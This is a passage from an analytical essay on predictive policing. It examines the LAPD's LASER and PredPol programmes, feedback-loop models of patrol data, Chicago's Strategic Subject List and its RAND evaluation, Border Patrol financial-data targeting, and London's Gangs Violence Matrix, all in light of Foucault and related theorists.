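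Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) began in September 2011 and covered 16 of the LAPD's 21 areas by 2018. LAPD staff and a research firm designed it and compared it to laser surgery that removes tumours. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) sets out how the programme scored people. A person got five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on their record. Each "quality police contact" in the past two years added one point.

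The twelve people with the most points in each area became its "Chronic Offenders". Officers received a bulletin on each one, with the person's photograph, address, vehicles and arrest history. It stated that the person was not wanted and that the information alone did not justify a stop or an arrest. These people come close to Foucault's delinquent, since officers had a biography of each but no current offence to investigate.

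The sociologist Sarah Brayne spent two and a half years with the LAPD and interviewed or observed 75 people. In Brayne (2017), *Big Data Surveillance*, an officer explains that the score includes "one point for every police contact". Asked why he stopped people with high scores, an officer gave the example of a man who jaywalked one day and failed to use his turn signal the next, and added, "So that's two points". A high score gave officers a reason to look for someone, and each stop then raised the score. A man on parole with a violent record would start with 10 points. After six stops he would have 16 and would outrank a man who had 15 points from three of the five-point criteria and no stops.

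The LAPD's account differs. Staff told the Office of the Inspector General that a contact counted only if the officer's notes mentioned a gun, so a stop for jaywalking would not have counted. But none of the documents the LAPD supplied defined the term, and the department's areas chose and documented people inconsistently. The auditors also found that most Chronic Offenders had few or no contacts with the police, and officers often reported being unable to find them. Brayne's interviews show that the rule, as officers in one division understood it, contained a feedback loop, but the audit suggests that the loop could rarely have operated for most people on the lists.

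An officer told Brayne that close surveillance might make a man think "they're on to me", and the LAPD sent letters to some Chronic Offenders. The surveillance and letters could start a looping effect, but neither Brayne nor the auditors studied how people on the lists saw themselves. Officers also gave Brayne a legal reason for using points, which was that they could not target people by race and did not want to appear to be keeping a list of gang members. As with bail recommendations in Kentucky, the score was useful partly because it protected the officials who used it.

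### How a record can confirm itself

A feedback loop can arise even if the police are not prejudiced. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but by chance the police have recorded 50 offences in district A and 51 in district B. They have one patrol, and each week they send it to the district with more recorded offences, where it finds five offences.

| Week | Record in A | Record in B | B's share |
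|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 51 | 50% |
| 1 | 50 | 56 | 53% |
| 10 | 50 | 101 | 67% |
| 20 | 50 | 151 | 75% |

After 20 weeks, B has three times as much recorded crime as A. Every entry is a real offence, and every prediction that the patrol would find crime in B came true. But A's unchanged record is not evidence that little happened there.

Suppose that residents of each district also report 20 offences a week. After 20 weeks the records show 551 offences in B and 450 in the other district. B's share is only 55 per cent, but the patrol has still gone there every week. The residents' reports make the record more accurate but do not change where the patrols go, because the rule sends every patrol to the district with more recorded offences.

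In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied a less rigid rule using an urn. The urn starts with one ball for each recorded offence, red for district A and black for district B. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back, and send an officer to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

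When crime is equal in both districts, the long-run share of red balls is random and follows a beta distribution that depends only on the starting numbers. With 50 red and 51 black balls, the share will usually settle between 40 and 60 per cent. With one ball of each colour, any share is equally likely. The police never learn that the districts have equal crime, but usually the patrols do not all end up in one of them.

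When crime differs, they do. If n stands for the number of balls of a colour and λ for the chance that an officer finds a crime in that district, the chance that the next new ball is black is

n_B λ_B / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

If the chance of finding a crime is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, B should get 11 out of every 21 patrols, or about 52 per cent. But once 60 per cent of the balls are black, about 62 per cent of new balls will be black, so B's share keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run all the patrols go to B.

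With rates this similar, the long-run result would take a very long time to appear. A rough calculation from the same formula, starting with 50 balls of each colour, suggests that A would still get about 29 per cent of patrols after more than a million recorded crimes. The process was much faster when Ensign and colleagues used estimates for two areas of Oakland, California, whose rates differed more, and removed 1 per cent of the balls each day to imitate PredPol's limited memory. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly all patrols went to an area that should have received 57 per cent of them.

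Adding crimes reported by residents weakens the loop considerably. If reports accurately reflect crime and count as much as discoveries, the paper's formula gives that Oakland area about 60 per cent of patrols instead of 57. With rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the error is little more than one percentage point. However, when Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

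They also proposed a correction. If police spend 90 per cent of their time in one district, they should discard 90 per cent of the offences that patrols discover there before updating the forecast, but keep all the offences that residents report. In the simulations, this brought the forecasts close to the true rates. To use this correction, a police force must record whether a resident or a patrol first noticed each offence.

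The correction matters for a Foucauldian argument by Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns, which Benbouzid discusses in *Values and Consequences in Predictive Machine Evaluation*. Rouvroy and Berns argue that people can disobey a law or dispute it in court, whereas machine learning derives its norms from what people already do. Discrimination then seems to come from reality, and critics can fault the algorithm only for reinforcing it. Benbouzid replies that this argument leaves critics more powerless than they need to be. His case is strong here, since Marsan could test the formula, and Ensign and colleagues could identify which records distort it and how to discount them.

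### The Oakland simulation

Kristian Lum and William Isaac published the best-known test of PredPol's formula in 2016. To find out whether police records misrepresent where crime happens, they needed a measure of crime that did not come from the police. As Isaac (2018) explains in *Human in the Loop*, they used a national health survey to estimate how many people used illegal drugs in each part of Oakland. The estimated users lived all over the city, but police drug records were concentrated in West Oakland and Fruitvale, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes.

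When Lum and Isaac ran the formula on the police records, it chose almost the same neighbourhoods where the records were concentrated. Police following it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and other groups at one and a half times the white rate. The formula therefore passed on a bias already in the records, even without feedback. In a second run, they added a 20 per cent chance each day that officers in a targeted box would discover additional crime. The formula then gave the boxes it had already chosen a higher and higher likelihood of crime, but this rise came from discoveries the researchers had assumed.

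Critics objected that people may not buy or use drugs near home. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where both researchers worked, replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents involved possession, and that a person's home is a reasonable guide to where they possess drugs. It added that even representative data would become unrepresentative once the algorithm directed patrols. This is true only if the patrols' findings are added to the data.

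A stronger objection is that PredPol's forecasts mostly concerned burglary and car crime. Isaac answers that he and Lum chose drugs because a health survey provided an independent measure. He adds that the company's lobbyist listed drug crime among the crimes it predicted in emails to the San Francisco police in 2012 and 2013. There is also evidence that drug records depend on where the police look. New York City police made 1,851 arrests for possessing marijuana in public in 1994 and 39,212 in 2003. Marijuana use is unlikely to have risen twentyfold in that time, but the police had moved enforcement from transit and tourist areas towards public housing.

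### The Los Angeles trial

Between November 2011 and January 2013, the LAPD tested PredPol in three divisions. Each day the software and a police analyst produced separate maps, and officers received one of the two at random, without knowing its source. On days with PredPol maps, average patrol levels were associated with a 7.4 per cent fall in burglary, car theft and theft from cars, compared with 3.5 per cent on days with analysts' maps. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, presents this as a significant advantage over the analysts, but the researchers later wrote that the estimates were too imprecise to show that PredPol had done better.

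*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examines arrests in the same trial. According to Benbouzid, Brantingham and Mohler held shares in PredPol. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between PredPol days and the other days (p = 0.70, so chance alone would often produce differences this large). Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on PredPol days, but arrests inside the boxes on the map were about twice as high.

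A critic who expects a feedback loop would expect this doubling. The researchers attribute it to PredPol's choice of boxes with more crime, and they compare the percentage of crimes that led to an arrest:

| Division | Analysts' boxes | PredPol's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 10.3% | 10.7% |

Only the difference in Foothill was statistically significant. These figures are some evidence against a loop, because officers who discover an offence on patrol can often arrest someone on the spot. If patrols had discovered many more offences in PredPol's boxes, the percentages should have risen, but they did not.

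The trial also had limits that matter for the critics' case. It did not count stops that ended without an arrest. It compared PredPol with analysts who used the same department's records, so any bias they shared would not show up. PredPol days and analyst days alternated at random for five to eight months in each division, so crimes recorded on either kind of day were used in the next forecasts, which makes bias that built up slowly hard to detect.

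The best reason to doubt a runaway loop in Los Angeles is that the crime in question is burglary, which patrols rarely come across in progress. Victims come home, find a broken window and call the police, whether or not a patrol has been nearby. Brantingham and colleagues therefore argue that any self-reinforcement would draw officers towards places where people ask for help. They accept that their result may not hold for arrests or for crimes that officers have more discretion to pursue.

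Victims' reports are not independent of policing either. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which 10 per cent more officers per resident was associated with a 1.54 per cent rise in the reporting rate for household thefts. If the same held between neighbourhoods, and patrols followed the records, the feedback loop would be weak, with an initial 1 per cent increase in patrols growing to about 1.18 per cent and then levelling off.

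Police conduct can also discourage people from reporting crime. One study Isaac cites estimates that residents of minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. Benbouzid thinks neglect is the main danger with PredPol, because many victims expect nothing from the police and never call. An algorithm that learns from complaints will then send patrols to people who do call, and the neighbourhoods it misses will continue to look safe.

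### Causing a crime and causing its record

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen use an imagined case to show how a high risk score could help cause the crime it predicts. Terrell, an 18-year-old with no criminal record, receives a high score that leads a judge to send him to prison for five years. Another prisoner blackmails him, he joins a gang for protection, and after his release he kills someone for the gang. They argue that developers should separate causes of offending that depend on the prediction from causes that would operate anyway, in order to detect such cases, and that a tool should estimate how likely a person is to reoffend under each possible sentence.

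In the example of the two districts, the prediction causes no crime. The offences in B would have happened anyway, and the patrol affects only whether they are recorded. The question here is instead how many offences the police would have recorded if they had gone to A. An independent survey of victims could expose the error, because it would find equal crime in both districts. It would not expose a prediction like Terrell's, because the killing happened and any accurate measure of crime would include it.

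Officers told Brayne that, under LASER, a stop could add a point to a person's score even when the officer found nothing more serious than jaywalking. The score therefore partly measured police attention. Repeated stops might also make someone lose his job and so push him towards crime, as police restrictions did to Foucault's gilder in Rouen, but nobody has shown that LASER had this effect.

Patrols can also lower the forecast for a box by deterring burglars, because victims then report fewer burglaries. For burglary, this effect may well outweigh any feedback loop that patrols create.

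A recording loop occurs when forecasts change where officers go, officers record more wherever they go, and the crimes they discover or stops they make enter the next forecast without any correction for patrol time. Drug possession fits these conditions well, but burglary mostly does not. Forecasts also often failed to change where officers went. The Office of the Inspector General found that officers usually spent little time in PredPol's boxes, and that much of the recorded time came from cars driving through or vehicles that were not in service.

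### The end of both programmes

In 2018 the LAPD told its areas to stop entering people in the Chronic Offender database, and in April 2019 it announced that it would end the programme, as Courthouse News reported in *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*. It dropped PredPol a year later. In a memo quoted by BuzzFeed News, the police chief, Michel Moore, blamed the pandemic's financial effects and denied that activists' concerns were the reason. The auditors had already found too little evidence to say whether PredPol reduced crime.

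R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 review, finds mixed evidence for forecasting where crime will occur. It describes the most transparent versions as an extension of hotspot policing, which has strong support, but finds little independent proof that the software adds anything. It cites *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024), a systematic review of 161 studies, of which only six had tested a tool in the field with random assignment and checked whether crime had simply moved elsewhere.

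R Street Institute also cites a 2023 analysis of about 23,600 forecasts that Geolitica, formerly PredPol, made for Plainfield, New Jersey. The forecasts almost never matched a reported crime. If patrols had followed them and recorded crimes wherever they went, the forecasts should have looked accurate. Officers either ignored the forecasts or found little when they followed them, so the forecasts did not generate the crime records that would have confirmed them.

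The other review published that month, the Home Office's *The predictors of police demand* (2026), covers 62 British papers and does not evaluate any prediction software. It found that burglary, robbery and theft were higher where deprivation and inequality were higher, though it states that such associations do not establish causes. The Markup had found that PredPol's forecasts fell disproportionately on poor, Black and Latino neighbourhoods in the United States. If the British pattern also holds there, forecasts based on victims' reports would often point to poor neighbourhoods even without a feedback loop. To show that a loop had made the disparity worse, researchers would need to know who first noticed each crime and where officers had been patrolling.

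## Chicago's list of people expected to shoot or be shot

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department sent its district commanders the names of 426 people whom a statistical model had rated as unusually likely to be murdered. The department called this the Strategic Subject List, but many people knew it as the "heat list". Within five years almost 400,000 people had a score, which covered the risk of shooting someone as well as the risk of being shot. Chicago's list bears on a dispute among readers of Foucault over whether such tools discipline individuals, as prisons did, or manage risks across a population, where particular individuals matter little.

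### From likely victims to persons of interest

The idea for the list came from research on victims. Andrew Papachristos, a sociologist at Yale, had studied how a person's risk of violence depends on whom they know. *Tragic, but not random* used six years of Chicago records to map networks of people whom the police had arrested together. These networks held less than 6 per cent of the city's population but 70 per cent of its nonfatal gunshot victims. A person's odds of being shot rose with the number of victims they were connected to. According to Upturn, a group that researches technology and civil rights, Papachristos's work inspired the list, but he did not help to create it.

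Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the model. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes its first version, which had only two inputs. A person had a first-degree link if the police had arrested them together with someone who later became a homicide victim. A second-degree link ran through one more person. If A was arrested with B, and B was arrested with a later victim C, then A had a second-degree link to C. The model added up the links from the past five years, weighted recent ones more heavily, and fitted a curve in which each further link raised the risk by more than the last. For people with many links, the curve gave odds of being killed thousands of times higher than the general public's. That figure came more from the shape of the curve than from any evidence, so the researchers capped it at "500+".

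For the first people on Chicago's list, this calculation counted only their connections. It used nothing about their offences, character or upbringing, whereas Foucault's delinquent has a thick file. But a police operations centre then reviewed the names using its own intelligence, and some of the highest scorers never reached the list. The model predicted who would be killed, but the police treated the list as people to watch. Commanders learned that those on it were "persons of interest", and headquarters advised commanders to use the city's existing anti-gang programmes where possible.

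The builders later changed the model's inputs and what it predicted. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists eight inputs for the fifth version: how often the person had been shot, how often they had been the victim of a serious assault, their age at the latest arrest, gang affiliation, the recent trend in their involvement in crime, and arrests for violence, weapons and drugs. This version predicted whether someone would become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, within 18 months. A sixth version, renamed the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, dropped gang affiliation and drug arrests and sorted people into tiers.

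A newspaper analysis reposted by the AI Incident Database found that having been shot or assaulted predicted future gun violence far better than an arrest for possessing a weapon. A man could therefore get a high score mostly because he had been injured. The best argument for listing likely victims and likely shooters together is that victims and offenders in Chicago's shootings are often the same people. Even so, a man who may be shot because of a gambling debt needs something different from a man who is planning to shoot someone. Saunders and colleagues report that the lack of a distinction caused problems for officers, who could not tell from the list whether they were dealing with a likely victim or a likely shooter.

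The category also left out many of the people it was supposed to protect. Everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years got a score, including people arrested for minor, nonviolent offences. A gunshot survivor with no arrest record got none, because the department gave permanent identification numbers only to people it had arrested and fingerprinted. In the pilot year, 85 of the city's 405 homicide victims had no criminal record. This is a clear example of power/knowledge, because the police could estimate danger only for people they had already held in custody.

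### Visits, letters and heavier charges

The best-known use of the list was the Custom Notification Program, which also began in 2013. *Algorithmic paranoia* (Sheehey, 2018) describes how officers, working with social workers and community leaders, took a letter to a high-scoring person's home. The letter listed the person's earlier arrests, their known associates, and the sentences the person could expect for further violence. The visitors also offered access to social services. If the police later arrested the person for any crime, the district commander was to seek the "highest possible charges". The police delivered roughly 1,400 of these notifications between 2013 and 2016.

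From March 2015 officers wrote scores into arrest reports, which prosecutors and other agencies could read. Commanders could also use the score as one of ten criteria for a programme that sought stricter prosecution of repeat offenders. A high score could thus expose a likely victim to harsher prosecution, even if that person had never been convicted. The Chicago Office of Inspector General objected that the policy could in effect punish people for crimes nobody had proved.

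### The evaluation of the pilot

Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, studied the 426 people on the first list for a year. The police refused to choose names at random, so the researchers needed another comparison group. Many people with similar scores were not on the list, because each district was supposed to get its own top 20 and the operations centre had left out some high scorers. The researchers took 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim and gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, race, arrests and earlier contact with the police. The weighted group carried about as much information as 273 people. Its scores were still somewhat lower than those of the listed people, and the researchers adjusted for this.

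| In the following year | Odds for listed people, compared with similar unlisted people | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 1.04 | No |
| Shot | 0.80 | No |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | No |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |
| Arrested for anything | 1.22 | No |
| Recorded in an officer's contact card | 1.48 | Yes |

The list did not protect the people on it. Monthly homicides across the city fell by about four after it began, but the decline had already started. When the researchers tested earlier months as the start date, they found similar or larger falls.

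The model had nevertheless found people in real danger. Three of the 426 people on the list were killed within the year, a rate of 0.7 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent of the 17,754 people with links and 0.03 per cent of people who had arrest records but no links. But 402 of the 405 people who were killed were not on the list. A commander who tried to prevent murders by working through the names would have spent nearly all the effort on the 423 people who were going to survive the year anyway.

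Critics most often quote the increase in arrests for shootings, which rests on nine people arrested from the list and five from the matched group. The researchers tested five outcomes related to gun violence, which makes it more likely that one would look significant by chance. If the effect is real, it could mean that police attention drove people to violence, as Foucault thought prison did. Saunders and colleagues doubted this because extra contact with the police did not explain the arrests, and officials told them that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. The records were not enough to settle the question, because only five of the nine arrests had a date for the shooting.

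RAND also observed presentations at the department's crime-strategy meetings, and in 69 per cent of them nobody mentioned the list. Most districts told officers to visit the people on the list, or to approach them "if noticed". At some meetings, senior officers advised commanders to stop arresting listed people for minor offences and find ways to detain them for longer.

According to MeriTalk, the police replied that RAND had tested an early version of the model. They were right, and the developers had since reported that 29 per cent of the 400 people with the highest scores were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If that is right, the later model was far better at finding people at risk. However, neither RAND nor the department evaluated the second to fifth versions, and officers could not have learned from a better forecast what to do when they visited someone on the list.

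### What officers thought a score meant

When the inspector general's staff interviewed police about the fifth version, one district commander estimated that 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members or associates. A district intelligence officer said all of them were. The figure in the department's data was 16 per cent. Two commanders knew of no formal training in how to use the scores, and the only training material for commanders described inputs that the model no longer used.

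These interviews are among the best evidence for a Foucauldian reading of the list. The model scored people whom the police had arrested, and some officers took the score as a description of what kind of person they were dealing with. In his 2024 presentation *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, the RAND evaluator Hollywood blames early failures of communication for the idea that the list was a "bad guy list", and he calls the later model largely a victim prediction system. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the statistics mostly identified people at risk of being shot and some officers saw those people as criminals.

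The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. People arrested for the first time in that period had no score, and people who had stayed out of trouble kept their old ones. The department also retained scores for people who had not been arrested again in the four years after their scores were calculated. Every sworn officer could look up the scores. The county sheriff also had access, although senior police staff told the inspector general that no outside agency did.

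The police ended the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after the federal grant period closed. They had received $3.8 million to develop the models but had never obtained the algorithm from the Illinois Institute of Technology, so they could not have run it on their own. Custom notifications continued, using referrals from other sources.

### Managing risk or watching individuals

Several theorists think Foucault's account of discipline no longer describes this kind of practice. In *The New Penology* (1992), the American legal scholars Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon argued that criminal justice officials had largely stopped asking why a particular person broke the law or how to reform them. Officials instead sorted people into groups by risk, as insurers do, and tried to contain the dangerous groups at a reasonable cost. They could count such a prison system a success if it allocated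 cells efficiently, even if no prisoner was reformed.

The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze had drawn a broader contrast, between discipline and control, in *Postscript on the Societies of Control* (1990). Discipline moved people through a series of closed places, such as the school, the barracks and the factory, and shaped them in each, while control works in the open and adjusts constantly. Deleuze borrowed the image of a city where an electronic card opens each barrier but may fail to on a given day. The system only has to read the card, not shape the cardholder's character. Deleuze called the person it deals with a "dividual", someone divisible into separate pieces of data.

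Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns argue that computers collect traces that mean little by themselves, find correlations among them, and prompt action before a person has decided anything. No one asks what the person intended, so the person has no chance to explain or refuse. In *The Politics of Possibility* (2013), Louise Amoore finds something similar in border security, where software combines fragments such as a travel route and a method of payment. The resulting flag concerns what a traveller might turn out to be, and officials can act on it even if the possibility is remote. In *The Epistemology of Algorithmic Risk Assessment* (2019), Yosef Mehozay and Eran Fisher argue that older theories of punishment assumed either a rational person who deserved blame or a damaged one who needed treatment, whereas algorithms use only patterns of behaviour and require no such theory.

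De Laat answers that these writers end their analysis too early. After a model picks out the people who seem likely to breach an institution's norm, officials examine them closely and can penalize them. The model may break a person into data, but the officials scrutinize a particular individual. Matzner similarly argues that a database match has consequences when an officer treats someone as a suspect, and that the officer is then dealing with a whole person again.

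Chicago police removed names from their data before sending it to the Illinois Institute of Technology, where researchers calculated scores for the anonymous rows. The department then matched the scores to names. Deleuze and Amoore describe the anonymous scoring well, especially in the pilot, when a person's score depended entirely on what had happened to other people. Hollywood reports that the sixth version of the model adjusted the scores of people often arrested together to make them similar, which tied each person's score even more closely to their associates. But de Laat and Matzner are right that the individual returned. After the department restored the names, officers visited homes, filled in contact cards and looked for suspects.

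Feeley and Simon's theory fits the advice about longer detention, and it fits a score that covered everyone with a recent arrest and served no plan of reform. But Feeley and Simon also expect competent managers, and Chicago's police never made the scores part of their routine. Deleuze's account of constant adjustment fits even less well, because the scores did not change for more than two years. The notification letters are evidence against Rouvroy and Berns, and against Mehozay and Fisher. In them, the police addressed a person by name, listed the likely consequences and assumed that the reader could choose. But the police sent about 1,400 letters, and nearly 400,000 people had scores, so most of those people received no letter.

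Whether the attention amounted to discipline is a harder question for de Laat. Being shot does not breach a norm, so the likely victims on the list do not fit an account that starts with a norm and a likely offender. Looking for the worst-affected groups is closer to Foucault's smallpox example, which he called normalisation. The police also did little to correct people or to examine them again. Few people on the pilot list received any definite intervention, and later a person could go four years without an arrest and keep the same score. The list made people into suspects, but it used few of the methods that Foucault thought would train them to behave differently.

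### Acting as if the crime will happen

Sheehey thinks the dispute over discipline misses the list's most important feature, how it organises time. She calls this "temporal governmentality", adapting Foucault's word for how people direct the conduct of others. Police ordinarily respond to a crime after it happens. Sheehey argues that to prevent a crime that may never happen, they have to act as though it will. They treat a possible future as settled based on old arrests, which also appear settled in the data, whatever actually happened on the day.

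She calls this attitude paranoid, in the sense that a paranoid person wants to have foreseen every bad surprise. She also argues that it closes off the future unequally. In the data Chicago released, more than half of the people with scores above 250, the level at which the police paid closer attention, were Black, as were about 90 per cent of the 154 people with the maximum score of 500. Race was not an input, and the inspector general noted that the racial make-up of everyone with a score matched that of people arrested in the city. Sheehey argues that earlier policing shaped those arrests, so the list carried the effects of that policing forward.

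Sheehey's account explains some of the list's odder features, such as a warning that fixed the severity of a charge before there was a crime. It also fits the people whose scores never changed, because their pasts did determine how the police would see them. It explains the RAND results less well. In most of the meetings that the researchers observed, nobody discussed the people on the list, which would be strange if the police regarded the murders as certain. The clearest effect on arrests seems to have come from officers who consulted the list after a shooting. They were using a forecast to solve past crimes, which is the reactive policing that Sheehey contrasts with prediction.

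It also does not follow that police who act to prevent a shooting treat it as certain. A doctor who warns a patient about a 5 per cent risk of a stroke acts before the event without treating it as inevitable. The police could likewise have visited people in danger to offer help without assuming that they would shoot someone or be shot. Chicago's warning was different because it included a promise of the highest possible charges, which the department could have dropped without changing the model.

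### Whether an unknown score can discipline anyone

Foucault's most famous image of discipline is the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a circular prison with a watchtower in the middle. The prisoners know that a guard could be watching but can never tell when, so they behave as if one always is. The prison needs fewer guards because the prisoners partly police themselves, which they do only if they know about the tower.

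Mark Andrejevic, a media scholar, argues in *Automating Surveillance* (2019) that automated monitoring means institutions no longer have to persuade people to watch themselves, as they did when watching was expensive. Once computers can collect and sort records about everyone, an institution can try to step in before an unwanted event, whether or not anyone has changed their behaviour out of caution. Secrecy may even help, since people who do not know what the system looks for cannot avoid it.

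Most people with a score in Chicago were in the position Andrejevic describes. They did not know their score, and police did not explain the stops it led to. They could suffer from the score but could not use it as a standard to live up to. Knowing it would not have helped much, because nobody can undo having been shot, and most of the other inputs also counted past events. De Laat himself is pessimistic, because people who do not understand a model cannot tell how to comply. This weakens his case for calling the practice discipline, at least in the sense of training people to correct themselves.

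Discipline in Foucault's work does not always depend on people controlling their own behavior. French prison staff kept "moral accounts" and used them to make a punishment harsher or milder, whether or not the prisoner had seen them. Officers can likewise watch and constrain a person who does not know they have a score. An unknown score cannot produce a looping effect on its own, because the person has no classification to react to.

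Two groups in Chicago knew more about the list. People who received a letter knew that the police had singled them out. The pilot could not measure what difference this made, since only one of the 22 districts sent letters, and they reached fewer than 5 per cent of the people on the list. The second group, potentially much larger, had heard of the list through the press. National newspapers and websites were writing about the "heat list" by 2014, and a young man with an arrest record might well have wondered whether he was on it. He would then have been like Bentham's prisoner, who knows about the tower but cannot see into it. If anyone in Chicago disciplined himself because of the list, he may have been responding to the publicity and not the score. The RAND study compared people on the list with people off it, so it would have missed any effect the publicity had on both.

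### Drivers picked out by the US Border Patrol

Police lists of this kind have been rare in the United States. Hollywood names only two others, Operation LASER in Los Angeles and a sheriff's programme in Pasco County, Florida, where deputies visited "prolific offenders" and a newspaper reported cases of harassment. All three relied mainly on records that police had made. More recent reporting describes a federal agency that uses records from other sources.

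In November 2025, the Associated Press reported that the US Border Patrol was monitoring millions of drivers across the country and singling out those whose journeys looked suspicious (Tau and Burke, 2025, *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*). 404 Media later revealed that the same programme also used financial data (Cox, 2026, *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*). The Border Patrol has Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams in at least two places, one near the Canadian border and one near the Mexican. The teams pass information to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

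Cox's evidence comes from a prosecution in Montana. In May 2026 a highway patrol officer stopped a man driving to Wisconsin and told him that his number plate was partly obscured. The man had cannabis products in the car and said they came from the licensed California farm where he worked. Officers charged him with driving under the influence, and prosecutors later added a charge of possession with intent to distribute. During the case his side received a document from a Border Patrol analyst. The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data* quotes the document as referring to "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* reports that the analyst had also looked at the man's arrest history.

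De Laat uses the term "polypanopticon" for surveillance that combines an institution's own files with data from other organisations. A bank records a payment to keep its accounts, and an analyst later reads it as a sign of drug trafficking. Amoore's account closely fits the first part of the Montana case, because the analyst started from a pattern of transactions and had no report of a crime. At the roadside, the driver became a suspect in just the way de Laat and Matzner describe.

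The documents describe an analyst reviewing databases but do not show whether a statistical model produced a score. Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, says it acts within the law, but it would not tell Cox what financial activity it monitors or whether it obtains warrants. In October 2026 the privacy organisation EPIC complained in *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* that the agency still refused to explain how it acquired the records.

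The officers did find drugs in Montana, but one find doesn't show how often the predictions are right, because the document came to light through a prosecution. A driver whom the police search and release gets no court file and may never learn why they chose him. The official reason for the Montana stop was a number plate, and if other officers record their stops the same way, nobody outside the agency can count how often the predictions are wrong. In Chicago, however, RAND could compare a fixed list of names with what happened to the people on it.

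## London's police database of gang members

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) kept a database of gang members, called the Gangs Violence Matrix, from 2012 until early 2024. Officers first decided that someone belonged to a gang, and software then scored how violent that person was. In Chicago, the model first scored everyone with a recent arrest, and some officers then assumed that a person with a score was in a gang. The Matrix listed 3,881 people at its peak in August 2017. Housing officers, schools and job centres could learn that someone was on it, so the label affected people well outside the criminal courts.

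### How officers chose and scored people

In August 2011, riots spread across London after police shot dead a man in Tottenham. Politicians blamed gangs, although police identified only about a fifth of the people they arrested in London as gang members. According to StopWatch, which campaigns on police stops and searches, the Met and the then mayor, Boris Johnson, introduced the Matrix in 2012 in response to the riots.

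The Met's rules defined a gang as a fairly durable, mostly street-based group of young people who commit crime and violence and who are seen, by themselves and others, as a distinct group. A "gang nominal" was anyone the police had identified as a member using reliable intelligence from more than one source. One source could be a partner such as the local council, and a person could be a gang nominal without a conviction. Amnesty International's *Trapped in the Matrix* (2018) found that officers also relied on social media and music videos. Amnesty objected that a video of a young man with his neighbours may show only where he lives and what music he likes.

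Each person then received a harm score based on recorded violence, weapons offences and police intelligence. Serious and recent events counted for more. The software used the score to label people red, amber or green, with red for those it rated most likely to be violent. In October 2021 about 6 per cent of the list was red, 29 per cent amber and 65 per cent green.

The colours depended heavily on recent events. In 2021, 69 per cent of the listed people in custody were green, compared with 64 per cent of those at liberty. Prisoners are unlikely to be less dangerous than the others on the list, but they have less chance to commit a street robbery. A person's score could therefore fall to zero while they remained a gang nominal. On average, people stayed on the list for more than two years.

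### Who was on the list

According to figures Amnesty obtained, the Matrix listed 3,806 people in October 2017, of whom 78 per cent were Black. By the Met's count, Black people made up 27 per cent of those responsible for serious youth violence. The youngest person listed was 12, and 40 per cent of the list had a harm score of zero. The Mayor of London's *Mayor publishes Gangs Matrix review* (2018) gave similar figures from a larger study: 80 per cent of those listed were Black, three-quarters were under 25 and 38 per cent had a score of zero. It found that young Black men were over-represented relative to their likelihood of committing or suffering gang violence.

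Amnesty's comparison included a wide range of violence. The *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2022), by the mayor's office for policing (MOPAC), used narrower categories. Its figures cover Londoners under 25 in 2021.

| Group | Share who were Black |
|---|---|
| All Londoners under 25 | 22% |
| People charged with serious wounding | 45% |
| People charged with murder | 67% |
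| People charged with robbery | 69% |
| People newly added to the Matrix | 70% |
| People charged with firing a lethal weapon | 75% |
| Everyone on the Matrix | 76% |

The list looks very unequal compared with the figure for wounding, but almost proportionate compared with the figure for shootings. Shootings would be a fair comparison if this were a list of suspected gunmen, but two-thirds of the people on it were rated green, the lowest risk level.

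MOPAC also tested which facts about a person predicted being on the Matrix. People whom the police had suspected of robbery were 4.8 times as likely to be listed, though that suspicion was itself a police decision. People who offended in groups were 4.2 times as likely. After MOPAC's model accounted for these and other factors, Black people were still 1.9 times as likely as others to be listed. The model explained less than a third of the variation. Officers may have had intelligence about gangs that the model left out, or they may have been quicker to see a gang when the young men were Black. The figures cannot separate these explanations.

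In a separate MOPAC survey of 11,874 Londoners aged 11 to 16, 1 per cent said they had ever been in a gang. Answers to this question differed much less between demographic groups than answers to other questions about gangs. The result suggests that young people and police used the word "gang" differently. It does not prove that the list was wrong, because most people on the list were older and a teenager may call a harmless group of friends a gang.

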